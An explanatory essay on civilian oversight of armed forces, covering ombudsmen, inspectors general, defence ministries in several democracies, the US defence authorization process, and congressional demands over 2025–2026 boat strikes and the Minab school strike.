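# Civilian oversight institutions over armed forces and how well they work

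## What civilian oversight bodies do and how to judge them

Civilian oversight of the armed forces means finding out what a country's military is doing and being able to act on that information. Democracies divide this work among a defence ministry, legislative committees, auditors, inspectors general (officials inside a department who audit and investigate it) and, in many countries, an ombudsman who takes complaints from service members. Courts and the press also do some of it.

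In 1791 a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated a US force under General Arthur St. Clair, and the House of Representatives set up a special committee to investigate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members of Congress and their staff, most people regard this as the first formal congressional investigation. The committee asked for testimony from St. Clair and the Secretary of War, and for the government's papers. President Washington cooperated, but he concluded that a president should refuse to hand over papers whose disclosure would harm the public. American presidents and legislators still argue about the limits of that exception.

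### Why armed forces are hard to oversee

A state that wants protection has to arm an organisation strong enough to overthrow it. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) described the challenge as reconciling a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask with one subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

Armed forces are hard to control partly because they have force, but also because they know more than the civilians who oversee them. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who knows more about the job and may want something different from it. Voters delegate to a government, and the government delegates the use of force to the military. Ministers rely mostly on officers to tell them what a weapon can do, how long a campaign may last and what happened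 in a recent operation, and secrecy excludes many of the people who might give them a different account.

*Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) argues that military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. If that is right, oversight helps produce obedience.

Soldiers also depend on one another for their lives, which builds a loyalty that few other professions can match, as Lunn (2023) points out in *Ensuring Democratic Control of Armed Forces*. Armies need this loyalty in combat, but it makes soldiers slow to report their comrades.

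### Control and oversight

Civilian control means that elected civilians and their appointees, not officers, decide military policy. A coup is the clearest breach. Oversight concerns a different failure, in which the generals do not seize power and formally defer to the minister, but the minister does not know what they are doing, or knows but cannot correct it.

In established democracies, the second failure is the current concern. Lunn writes that none of them now seriously worries about a turbulent military, and that the danger is the influence a large, cohesive organisation can have on policy and budgets. Scholars of civil-military relations commonly list coups, military influence, civil-military tension, compliance, and delegation and monitoring as their main concerns. *How to Kill a Military Career* observes that when coups are no longer a concern, the other four are hard to separate.

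India shows that civilian control of the armed forces can be strong while oversight is weak. Ladwig and Mukherjee, in *Institutions of democratic control and oversight*, describe it as one of the few post-colonial states where civilian control has stood firm and unchallenged. There is little fear of a coup in Delhi, but parliament sees little of what the services do. Its defence committee cannot summon the defence minister or the heads of the army, navy and air force, and it has no permanent expert staff.

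Control and oversight overlap in practice. A defence ministry both gives orders and checks that officers carry them out, and a legislature that approves the military's budget is directing the military as well as monitoring it. Cole, Fluri and Lunn (2015), in *Oversight and Guidance*, a handbook for parliamentarians, call "control" an ambitious and sometimes unrealistic word for what parliaments can achieve. They prefer "oversight", which implies holding someone to account.

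### One killing, followed through the system

An invented case shows how the oversight bodies divide the work. A squad deployed abroad detains a farmer during a night search, and a sergeant shoots him while his hands are tied. The squad reports that he was armed and died in a firefight. Five soldiers and the farmer's brother saw the shooting.

The company commander has the first chance to learn the truth and the best evidence: radio logs, the ammunition count and perhaps drone footage. The commander can also question every soldier who was there. But doubting the false report means opening an inquiry that may end in questions about the commander's own leadership. If the commander signs the report, the defence ministry, thousands of kilometres away, receives one more enemy death in a weekly total. The ministry might get a different account from an embassy, or from a compensation claim that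 the brother files at the gate of the base. Otherwise it gets its facts from the people it supervises.

An inspector general, whose investigators do not answer to that commander, could reopen the matter. But the investigators would need a reason to look at this valley. A soldier's call to a hotline would give them one, and so might a planned inspection of how units report deaths, if its sample included this squad.

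One of the witnesses might prefer the ombudsman, who usually sits outside the chain of command. He may leave out the killing and write that his squad has turned on him since he refused to back the report. A careful ombudsman would ask what was in that report. The brother may be unable to use the office, because it exists mainly for service members.

The auditor has almost no way to detect the shooting of a prisoner, because accounts show what the deployment cost and the shooting adds almost nothing to that. The only trace is the compensation payment, though a run of such payments from a single unit would be worth asking about.

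Legislators will probably hear of problems in the armed forces late, from a newspaper, a constituent in the army or an inspector general's report. They can then hold a public hearing at which ministers and generals have to answer questions. American legislators are unusually well placed to do this. According to *Called to Testify*, a study of more than 6,500 witness appearances before the House Armed Services Committee, the defence committees have more direct access to senior officers than any other committee has to the agencies it oversees.

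That leaves the reporter, who cannot compel anyone to testify. But the brother can reach a reporter, and a published story can prompt every other body to act.

The powers of these bodies differ as much as their lines of sight. Details vary by country, but the usual division runs roughly like this:

| Body | What it can demand | What it can do about the killing |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Answers, logs and weapons from anyone in the unit | Impose minor punishments, suspend the sergeant, refer the case for prosecution |
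| Defence ministry | Any report or file, by order | Remove officers from their posts, rewrite the rules for using force |
| Inspector general | Files and interviews inside the department | Recommend discipline, pass evidence of crime to prosecutors |
| Ombudsman | Files and replies that bear on a complaint | Recommend a remedy, publish the findings |
| Legislative committee | Testimony and papers, under legal compulsion in the United States | Expose the case, change the law, press for cuts in funding |
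| Auditor | Accounts, contracts and payment records | Report to the legislature |
| Press | Only what the law gives any citizen | Publish |

Only a court, and none of the bodies in the table, can send the sergeant to prison for murder. Countries differ on whether that court is military or civilian. Ladwig and Mukherjee describe a scheme by the political scientists Kyle and Reiter with three levels of military court jurisdiction. In Portugal, the United States and Malaysia, military courts try the offences that matter for discipline and routinely defer to civilian courts when the two disagree over a case. In Bangladesh, Indonesia and India, military courts claim jurisdiction over nearly all crimes by soldiers, including human rights abuses, and can shield them from punishment. In Pakistan, Brazil and Thailand, they try civilians as well. The farmer's brother has by far the best prospects in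 the first group, but even there somebody has to bring a prosecutor the evidence.

### Routine inspection and alarms

A killing by soldiers could come to light because an inspector happened to look or because someone spoke up. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named these two routes "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, terms that political scientists still use. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, hoping to find and fix departures from Congress's goals and to discourage others. In fire alarm oversight, Congress creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from those goals and seek a remedy.

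Commanders testify every year on threats in their region and what they need to meet them, which *Called to Testify* classes as patrolling. Hearings on sexual assault in the ranks, or on troops in Iraq who lacked protection from roadside bombs, instead followed alarms raised by whistleblowers or the media.

Scholars had long cited the small number of systematic reviews by Congress as evidence that it neglected oversight. In their 1984 article, McCubbins and Schwartz replied that these critics were counting only patrols. A legislator who inspects a sample of decisions spends much of the time on ones to which nobody objects, and still misses every violation outside the sample. With alarms, other people do the searching and spend most of the time and money it requires. They cover far more decisions than a committee could, and they report only things that somebody objects to. Alarms also help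 where a law is vague, because a complaint gives legislators a concrete case on which to say what they meant. Relying on alarms can therefore be a rational choice for a busy politician and need not be a sign of neglect.

Patrols take a lot of work, for the agency as well as for Congress. In an interview with Henry Farrell, the intelligence scholar Amy Zegart said that in 2009 the Department of Homeland Security spent 66 work-years answering questions from Congress and gave more than 2,000 briefings. Even so, data gathered by the political scientist Joel Aberbach, and reported in *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson 2003), suggest that patrolling overtook answering alarms in later Congresses, at least in domestic policy. Aberbach argues that voters had lost faith in government after Vietnam and Watergate, so members of Congress began to win credit for looking for faults in existing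 programmes.

People who raise alarms about any agency, including the armed forces, have a stake in the outcome, and their reports are not necessarily credible, as Bawn (1994) notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*. A legislator has more reason to believe them when they stand to lose something by speaking up, when lying carries a penalty, or when they are known to want what the legislator wants. A soldier who risks a career to report a sergeant is therefore a good witness, but the same risk keeps most soldiers who could make such a report from speaking up.

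Secrecy does more damage to oversight that relies on outsiders to raise the alarm, because classification stops them from seeing what the agency does. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart counted 25,189 interest groups in a standard American directory for 2008, of which only 1,101, about 4 percent, dealt with foreign policy. Fewer still deal with intelligence. On such matters, Zegart told Farrell, "Legislators know only what the executive branch chooses to tell them." Ordinary military business is more open, and defence contractors lobby for their aircraft. But contractors will not raise the alarm when a soldier kills a farmer abroad, and the farmer's family cannot vote in the soldier's country. McCubbins and Schwartz based their case for alarms on constituents who can complain to a representative, so it is much weaker where the people harmed are foreigners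 or the programme is secret.

### Four questions to ask of any oversight body

A body's legal powers are a poor guide to whether it would have caught the sergeant. A better test is whether it gets the information, is willing to use it, and can force a change, and whether the people it watches can disable it.

An oversight body first needs information, because the rest of its work depends on it. Western audit offices can generally obtain records from their armed forces and publish what they find. According to Ladwig and Mukherjee, Russia's state auditor has often failed to get even the most basic information from the military.

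Overseers want to know what is going on less often than one might expect. In 1973 the director of the CIA tried to give Senator John Stennis, a leading overseer of the agency, a full account of its operations abroad. According to Johnson, Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" Knowing would have made him partly responsible. More ordinary motives also weaken oversight. Aberbach found that most congressional oversight is conducted in a general spirit of advocacy for the programmes under review, and Ladwig and Mukherjee warn that a committee of former officers may set out to protect the military's autonomy.

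An oversight body may also be well informed and motivated but lack the power to change anything. The Indian defence committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which need only adopt them or explain within three months why it has not. Ombudsmen and most inspectors general can likewise only advise. Publicity can partly compensate, since a minister may find press coverage harder to ignore than a memorandum. A legislature willing to use its control of the budget has more leverage.

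An organisation chart does not show the answer to the last question. India's auditor general has a constitutional footing and belongs neither to the government nor to parliament, which should protect the office from interference. But the defence ministry objected to the publication of its defence audits, and since 2017 the government has refused to put them online, on the ground that they could help hostile states. The audits continue, but researchers struggle to obtain the results and public debate suffers. Elsewhere, unfilled posts, smaller budgets or newly classified information may weaken oversight. The most basic limit is that the armed forces have weapons and their overseers do not. *Collections* (2025), an essay on American civil-military relations, concludes that laws and institutions can restrain armed people only to the degree that those people collectively agree to accept restraint.

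### Why the record misleads

The number of violations an oversight body records depends on both how much misconduct occurs and how much of it people report, so the count alone can't show how well the body works. In one hypothetical army, soldiers commit 10 unlawful killings in a year and witnesses report half of them. In another, soldiers commit 20 and witnesses report a tenth. The first army has 5 killings on record and the second has 2, although the second committed twice as many. If the first army then opens a complaints office that soldiers trust and reporting rises to 80 percent, its recorded killings rise from 5 to 8 with no change in how soldiers behave. A rise in complaints may therefore reflect worse conduct, more trust, or both.

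Deterrence also makes oversight hard to judge, because successful oversight of this kind "looks like no oversight at all" from the outside. Zegart notes that the prospect of a hearing can stop a bad idea before anyone acts on it. Intelligence officials talk of "the threat of the green felt table", meaning the hearing room.

Measures of activity are not much more reliable. Zegart found that the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, compared with 104 by the committee on foreign affairs. The gap suggests weak oversight, and the interviews support that reading: nearly all of the roughly 80 officials, legislators and staff Zegart spoke to thought oversight was poor. But a count of hearings alone cannot show whether they were thorough or merely ceremonial, and it omits the phone calls and emails through which staff do much of the work.

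A high acceptance rate can also make an oversight body look more effective than it is. Between 1999 and 2019, India's defence committee made 2,718 recommendations and the ministry accepted 66.6 percent of them, well above the usual 55 percent across Indian ministries. This could reflect the committee's influence, but it could equally be that a committee with one-year terms and no access to the service chiefs asks for things the ministry does not mind giving.

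Better evidence comes from sources that do not depend on the body being judged. Researchers can survey soldiers anonymously about what they have seen and whether they reported it, then compare the answers with the official count to get a rough idea of how many incidents the count misses. The other good source is a case that one body missed and another later exposed. Investigators can use the files to establish who had the facts, when they had them, and what they did with them.

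## Defence ministries run and staffed by civilians

Civilian officials and military officers work together in a defence ministry every day, on matters ranging from barracks contracts to war plans. Most countries once ran their armies and navies through separate departments, and single defence ministries are fairly new. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control*, the introduction to a set of studies in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, dates the American and Indian ministries to 1947, the British to 1964 and the Brazilian to 1999.

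A defence ministry stands between the head of government and the generals. This keeps commanders from getting so close to the leader that they crowd out civilian advice, although a good ministry also makes sure that the leader hears military advice.

### From a political decision to an order

Suppose a president wants to be able to break a naval blockade of an ally without bombing the blockading country's mainland, because that could start a much larger war. The ministry's civilian staff first write guidance for military planners on what the operation should achieve, what it must avoid and which allies will help.

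Officers then draft a plan that opens with air strikes on missile batteries along the mainland coast, because those missiles could sink the relief ships. The military reasoning is sound, but the plan breaks the president's condition. A civilian reviewer who notices this can send the plan back or take the problem to the minister. The minister can then ask the president to allow the strikes, accept heavier losses at sea, or pay for better defences on the ships.

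Civilians can also intervene through the budget. If the navy asks for two destroyers when the plan depends on minesweepers, the ministry's analysts can point out the mismatch, and the minister can change the request before the legislature sees it. The minister also decides which region will give up ships for the operation and has a say in which admiral will command it. If the president orders the blockade, the minister passes the order to that admiral.

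Civilians have the most influence over military plans when they write the guidance for them, because rejecting a plan after officers have worked on it for a year may leave the country without one. They also need to know the subject. An official who can't follow the target list may approve strikes without seeing that they break a condition set by the president.

### The American design

In the United States, orders run from the president to the Secretary of Defense, then to the officers who command forces in each region. Two staffs help the Secretary. The civilian-led Office of the Secretary of Defense makes policy, and the law makes its Under Secretary for Policy responsible for guiding and reviewing war plans. The Joint Staff consists mainly of officers and works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, who advises the president and the Secretary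 but commands no combat forces.

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 set up this division of labour between the US Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs, according to *How Do We Watch the Watchers?*, Alves Pimenta's 2023 dissertation on defence ministries. By Alves Pimenta's count, in 2022 civilians held all 25 leadership posts in the Secretary's office, and officers held 28 of the 29 under the Joint Chiefs. A Secretary can therefore put the same question to two groups with very different careers.

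American law makes recently retired officers wait before they can become Secretary of Defense. The worry is that they may still share their old service's views and have friends among the people they would have to overrule. The original 1947 rule required ten years off active duty. Congress cut this to seven in 2008, then in 2021 restored ten years for former generals and admirals.

Congress has waived the rule three times, each time by a special law. In 1950, early in the Korean War, it made an exception for George Marshall, who had led the army in the Second World War, but added that it was not approving further appointments of military men. It made another in 2017 for James Mattis, a Marine general who had retired in 2013, and a third in 2021 for Lloyd Austin, an army general who had retired in 2016. The Senate approved the Mattis waiver by 81 votes to 17 and the Austin waiver by 69 to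 27.

No president who asked for a waiver has failed to get one, so in practice the rule does little more than force a public debate. In *Opening Statement by Ranking Member Reed at SASC Hearing*, Senator Jack Reed recalled that the Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on civilian control before Mattis's nomination. The rule also covers only officers of the regular forces, so Pete Hegseth, who had served in the National Guard, needed no waiver to become Secretary in 2025.

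### The 2018 warning

In November 2018, while Mattis was Secretary, a bipartisan commission that Congress had created to review defence strategy warned that decision-making in the Pentagon was shifting from civilians to the military. Its report, *Providing for the Common Defense* (Edelman, Fox and colleagues), described civilian voices as "relatively muted" on central questions of defence policy.

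Their main example was the allocation of forces between regions. Sending an aircraft carrier from the Persian Gulf to the Pacific affects what allies and enemies in both places expect the United States to do, so the commissioners considered it a political decision as well as a military one. They feared that a plan to centralise such choices under the Chairman might work well operationally and still cause serious strategic problems. They thought the law already gave civilians enough authority, but that the Secretary and his civilian advisers had not used it effectively. They urged Congress to hold the Secretary to his duties under that law.

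The warning came from a retired officer as well as from civilians with their own influence to protect. Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who had led the navy and co-chaired the commission, told a reporter that the balance had shifted too far towards the military. The Pentagon's Under Secretary for Policy, John Rood, disputed the criticism and said he worked closely with the Joint Staff, according to *Military Sway At Pentagon Undermines Tenet Of Civilian Control, Report Finds* (2018).

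O'Hanlon (2018), in *Is civilian control of the military eroding?*, called the commission's language "seriously overstated". He reviewed the main disputes of the time, including North Korea, Iran, Afghanistan and Syria, and found that civilians and officers in the Pentagon broadly agreed and that the White House made the big decisions. He accepted that the allocation of forces deserved debate, but thought the issue too narrow to justify such a sweeping conclusion.

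O'Hanlon is right about the scope, but agreement between civilians and officers doesn't show that the civilians had much say. By his account, Mattis, the Chairman and the field commander persuaded a reluctant president to send more troops to Afghanistan. The Chairman and the field commander were serving generals, and Mattis had retired only four years earlier. Most of the civilian experts O'Hanlon knew at the Pentagon agreed with them. That could mean that the generals had a good case, or that nobody in the department was making a strong case for the alternative.

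### Staff cuts and dismissals in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about 10 percent of the total, according to Noury (2026) in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The losses were uneven, with the Space Force losing almost 14 percent of its civilians within months, according to Albon (2025) in *Space Force sees ‘outsized impact’ from civilian workforce cuts*.

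These figures are a poor measure of what happened to civilian oversight because they cover the whole department, where most civilians repair ships, run hospitals or manage supplies rather than review war plans. The Pentagon did not assess the effects of the cuts, so it has no good account of which functions suffered. Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026), summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, said that after an airstrike went wrong, the department was moving to restore as many as half of the roles Hegseth had cut. This second-hand account suggests that some of the cuts affected people whose work mattered to operations.

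A change in job security may matter more than the numbers. Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds* that in June 2026 the Trump administration converted thousands of federal posts, including some at the Pentagon, into jobs from which it can dismiss people at will. Analysts in such jobs have a reason to withhold advice that could get them dismissed. Alves Pimenta regards secure employment as one of the things that help civilian officials resist pressure from both politicians and officers.

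Hegseth has also removed many senior officers. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* counted at least 20 generals, admirals and civilian leaders who had left or lost their jobs since he took office, and ABC News' *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) described a much wider cut to the senior ranks. Dismissing a general is an ordinary use of civilian control, but officers who have watched colleagues lose their posts may be slower to bring a Secretary bad news.

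By then, several senior officers had raised concerns about a new defence strategy, according to a *Washington Post* report described in Fox News' *Defense secretary orders sweeping military overhaul to boost readiness*. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg denied any split and said that civilian and military leaders had worked on the strategy together.

Hegseth has not weakened every civilian office. In November 2026 he proposed raising the civilian who oversees special operations forces to the level of the secretaries who run the army, navy and air force. The change depends on Congress, according to *Hegseth wants to elevate the civilian special-ops chief* (Myers, 2026).

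### Who runs the ministry in five democracies

The American disputes concern a ministry with a large, experienced civilian staff, which many democracies lack. Pion-Berlin, Acácio and Ivey (2019), in *Democratically consolidated, externally threatened, and NATO aligned*, studied Israel, India, Taiwan, Spain and Poland. They chose countries where they expected to find strong ministries, because all five are democracies and each either faces a serious foreign threat or belongs to NATO, which asks its members to maintain civilian control.

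The researchers listed each ministry's leaders, from the minister's deputies down to department heads, and looked up their careers in official biographies, government gazettes and transparency websites. Where these were not enough, they used the local press, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, checking them against other sources. They coded everyone as civilian or military, counting retired officers as military. They then excluded posts that only an officer can hold, such as head of the navy. They used the United States, Britain and France as benchmarks.

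They also asked six yes-or-no questions about each ministry: whether it sits in a single chain of command, whether the minister is a civilian, whether most of its leaders are civilians, whether it plans for defence, whether its civilians give the military strategic guidance, and whether those civilians know enough about defence. They based their answers partly on published research and on country experts, so the scores involve more judgement than the headcounts.

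| Country | Leadership posts open to civilians | Held by civilians | Share | Tests passed, of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 24 | 7 | 29% | 1 |
| India | 38 | 34 | 89% | 3 |
| Taiwan | 17 | 5 | 29% | 2 |
| Spain | 18 | 9 | 50% | 3 |
| Poland | 28 | 19 | 68% | 1 |
| United States | 90 | 60 | 67% | 5 |
| Britain | 16 | 16 | 100% | 6 |
| France | 21 | 19 | 90% | 6 |

The United States lost only one point, because its Secretary of Defense, James Mattis, was a retired general. It scored higher than Poland despite having a slightly smaller share of civilian leaders. Pion-Berlin and colleagues distrust the Polish figure because experts told them that many of the people listed as civilians were actually military, often retired officers. They also found that 37 of the 60 American civilians worked on matters such as strategy and war planning, where civilian influence counts most.

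In all five countries, the ministry's civilians lacked the necessary defence knowledge. None of the top civilians in Israel's ministry in 2018 had a background in national security, although the country has plenty of experts outside government. Taiwan's civil service blocked attempts to bring in better-trained people. In Poland, civilian specialists often joined the armed forces first, because officers get better pay and easier entry to the ministry. The Polish military also withheld data that civilians needed for planning.

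Pion-Berlin and colleagues suggest that the problem is self-reinforcing. A government under threat, or in a hurry to meet NATO's military standards, gives defence jobs to officers because they already understand defence. Officers then gain more experience, civilians have fewer chances to learn, and the government has even less reason to appoint civilians. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it, and the Polish case suggests that the problem can also arise because officers who already hold power keep civilians ignorant.

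### Civilian officials as a second agent

A civilian ministry staff can give a minister better information about the military, but the staff also need oversight. Feaver treats the Pentagon's civilian officials as an extension of the politicians they serve, while Alves Pimenta argues that they are a second agent, with knowledge and interests of their own. A minister with two agents can check each one's account against the other's. In the blockade example, a minister who hears only from the navy will struggle to find out whether it has neglected minesweepers.

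A defence ministry's bureaucracy can resist the civilian who heads it. Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under President Carter, tried with the president's support to reduce the number of units in the Pentagon and centralise their work. The bureaucracy reshuffled the units without reducing their number.

Alves Pimenta used archives and interviews to compare the American system with those of Brazil and France. In Brazil, officers hold the crucial posts and most of the information, while civilians have little job security and have recently received no more than a day's training, so the country in effect has only one agent, the military. France recruits civilians by competition, trains them in dedicated schools and employs them on fixed contracts, though more officers work in the parts of the ministry tied to active missions. The Pentagon gives its civilians little training and instead hires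 people who already have expertise from universities, companies and research institutes.

The comparison can't show how much difference the civilian staff make, because Brazilian politicians also pay little attention to defence and Brazilian officers have more political influence than French ones. Any of these could explain why civilian control is weaker in Brazil.

### Does civilian staffing improve policy?

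Supporters of civilian staffing argue that people from outside the military bring different skills and are more willing to question habits. This has some historical support. According to Alves Pimenta's summary of his work, the political scientist Barry Posen found that civilians often push armed forces to innovate after a military failure, drawing on ideas from inside the services. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control* describes a more recent example in Argentina, where the ministry moved from military to civilian leadership and set up regular exchanges with officers so that civilians make the decisions but can draw on military knowledge.

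South Korea also brought more civilians into its ministry, with less effect. Ladwig and Mukherjee report that the military still controls defence strategy, weapons buying, officer education and joint plans. The number of civilians in a ministry is therefore a poor measure of their influence. The five-country study and Alves Pimenta's comparison also do not measure whether civilians produce better plans or purchases. A stronger test would compare the same kinds of decision in one ministry before and after civilians took over the relevant posts.

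India is the strongest evidence that appointing civilians is not enough. Its defence ministry has one of the highest civilian shares in the table, but many of its senior officials are generalists who rotate in from other ministries. The entrance examinations for the services that supply them test general knowledge, English and mathematics, and require no understanding of defence.

Ladwig and Mukherjee find that India's defence ministry has real power over budgets, weapons purchases and senior promotions, so its civilian officials can stop the services from doing many things. They have much less say over how the services use their weapons and people, and the military writes its own doctrine and war plans with almost no civilian guidance. Pion-Berlin and colleagues report that under a doctrine known as Cold Start, regional commanders on the border with Pakistan can decide when and how far to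 escalate. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, few military decisions need civilian attention more.

Anit Mukherjee calls this arrangement "strong, but uninformed bureaucratic control". It breeds resentment among officers, who must seek approval from people they consider ignorant, and he argues that it has made the armed forces less effective, especially at operating together. Another cause of that weakness was that, until 2019, the heads of the army, navy and air force were equals with no officer above them to make them cooperate.

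That year, India's government created a Chief of Defence Staff to head a new Department of Military Affairs inside the defence ministry. The reform brings military expertise into the ministry, but Ladwig and Mukherjee warn that it also reduces the role of civilian officials on military questions. India could instead have trained its civilian officials in defence, as France does.

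## Legislative defence committees and the annual defence authorization act

Civilian officials in a defence ministry belong to the same government that commands the armed forces, so a minister can order them to keep something quiet, but legislators are harder to silence. In the United States, the House and Senate armed services committees also draft a long annual law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy, permits programmes and imposes requirements on the Pentagon. Separate appropriation acts provide the money.

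### From budget request to signature

The president sends Congress a budget request, usually early in the year. The committees then call the Secretary of Defense, the heads of the services and the regional commanders to defend it. Members and their staff also visit bases and headquarters, and use what they learn to decide what to include in the bill.

The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*, a collection of papers on the 2026 bill, lays out the next steps. Seven subcommittees, covering subjects such as personnel, ships and cyber operations, each published a draft of its part of the bill. The chairman issued a complete draft, known as the chairman's mark, and the full committee debated and amended it in a session called a markup. The bill then went to the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the whole House may vote on, and then to the floor.

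The 2026 markup took 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). Members argued about the war with Iran, which the United States had begun in February. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) described the debates as politically charged.

The Senate committee writes its own bill at about the same time. Ending debate on the Senate floor usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a united minority can stop the bill there.

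The two chambers then have to agree on one text. Senior members of the two committees and their staff negotiate it, sometimes in a formal conference but in recent years mostly in private. Clauses that only one chamber has adopted have no legal force, and the negotiators drop many of them. Both chambers vote on the compromise, and the president signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did in January 2021 after President Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act.

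### Why a must-pass bill gives the committees leverage

Congress has passed a defence authorization every year since 1961. The air force could keep flying without one, because the appropriation acts pay for fuel and salaries. But the legal authority for many bonuses expires annually, and the Pentagon needs authorization for its construction projects. Few members want to explain to voters why they opposed a bill that raises soldiers' pay. The Senate's 2026 version includes a 3.6 percent rise, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

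A committee can use one of the NDAA's hundreds of clauses to demand that the Pentagon hand over an embarrassing report, even if the president would veto a separate bill demanding it. To block the demand, the president must either persuade the negotiators to remove it or veto the whole act, including the pay rise, construction projects and weapons programmes. Most presidents sign the act while objecting to such provisions.

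Other legislators also try to use the defence bill to pass unrelated measures. In July 2026 House Republicans arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identification rules for voters, to the bill before sending it to the Senate. The voting measure had passed the House in February but stalled because Republican leaders in the Senate said they lacked the votes for it (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Such additions can weaken the committees, whose leverage depends on everyone expecting the defence bill to pass, because an unrelated dispute gives senators another reason to let it fail.

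### Reports, confirmations, subpoenas and funding holds

The simplest tool is a reporting duty, a clause that orders the Pentagon to send Congress a document by a certain date. Such duties are easy to write, but the Pentagon faces no automatic penalty for missing the deadline. In June 2026, the Senate committee was still asking for a report on support to Ukraine that the previous year's act had required (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*).

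The Senate also votes on the appointment of the Pentagon's senior civilians and the promotion of senior officers. At confirmation hearings, senators commonly ask nominees whether they will testify when a committee calls them. Any single senator can slow a batch of promotions for reasons unrelated to the officers. Tommy Tuberville blocked hundreds in 2023 to protest the Biden administration's abortion policy. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald point out in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* that Tuberville was not trying to correct any military misconduct, but that few legislators elsewhere have any say over promotions.

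A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The majority party controls whether a committee issues one, so the minority can rarely use it. If an official refuses to comply, the chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The committee can sue instead, but the case may outlast the two-year Congress in which it began.

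A funding hold lets the committees enforce a demand for a document without a prosecutor. The law lets the department spend only part of a chosen budget until the committees receive the document, and the officials who manage that budget cannot lawfully release the rest. The committees have to choose the budget carefully, because withholding money for ammunition would hurt the troops they want to support, whereas withholding the Secretary's travel money affects the person who can release the document.

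### How Congress reorganised the Pentagon in 1986

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which set up today's division of labour between the Secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs, became law over the objections of the Secretary of Defense. Before then, the heads of the services gave military advice as a committee. Each had a service to protect, so their joint advice tended towards whatever all of them could accept. Regional commanders had limited authority over the units the services sent them. In 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran ended when a helicopter hit a transport aircraft in the desert, and critics blamed part of the failure on the services' inexperience in working together.

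In 1982 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General David Jones, told the House committee that the system needed reform. The House passed reform bills, but they made little progress in the Senate until Barry Goldwater, a Republican, became chairman of its armed services committee in 1985. Goldwater worked closely with Sam Nunn, the senior Democrat, and their staff published a 645-page study of the Pentagon's faults. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the service chiefs opposed the main changes. The Senate passed its bill 95 to 0, and the House passed its own 406 to 4. President Reagan signed the final bill in October 1986.

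The committees had advantages that they often lack. A serving Chairman had told them what was wrong, so they did not depend on the Secretary's account. Their staff had years to build the case, and both parties supported the act in large enough numbers to override a veto. The act made the Chairman the principal military adviser and strengthened the regional commanders at the expense of the service chiefs. The act is also one source of the influence that worried the 2018 commission on defence strategy.

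### The boat strikes, the school in Minab and the Secretary's travel budget

In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it said were carrying drugs. By 16 June 2026 it had disclosed 64 strikes, which killed at least 191 people, according to Stassis. Press reports said that in the first operation, on 2 September, a special operations team had attacked survivors of an initial strike. Hegseth refused to publish the footage but showed it to members of the House and Senate armed services committees.

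Congress wanted to be given the unedited video of the strikes, not just shown it. The fiscal 2026 act, which Trump signed in December 2025, withheld a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until the committees received it.

Withholding a quarter of an office's travel money puts little pressure on it for the first nine months of the fiscal year. The American fiscal year starts on 1 October, and an office that spends evenly will not use up the other three-quarters until the end of June. Until then it can ignore the clause without cancelling a trip. If Congress holds back 75 percent instead, the office reaches its limit at the end of December, about when the act usually becomes law.

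In June 2026 the Senate committee proposed exactly that. By then it had more demands, because a US Tomahawk cruise missile had hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes Reuters reporting that an initial military inquiry found US forces were probably responsible, and that the officers who prepared the target appeared to have used outdated intelligence.

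| What the Senate committee asked for in June 2026 | What had reached Congress |
|---|---|
| Unedited video of the boat strikes | A viewing of footage from the 2 September attack |
| Investigation of the Minab strike | Testimony in May that the inquiry was complex, but no findings |
| Investigations of three strikes in Yemen in 2025 | Still outstanding in June |
| Unredacted inquiry into the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro | Still outstanding in June |
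| Pentagon procedures for telling Congress about sensitive operations | Still outstanding in June |

Admiral Brad Cooper, who was directing the war, gave the testimony on Minab. He said the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. Archived copies of the school's website place it next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The discrepancy matters for judging the mistake, and the committees cannot settle it without the investigation's evidence.

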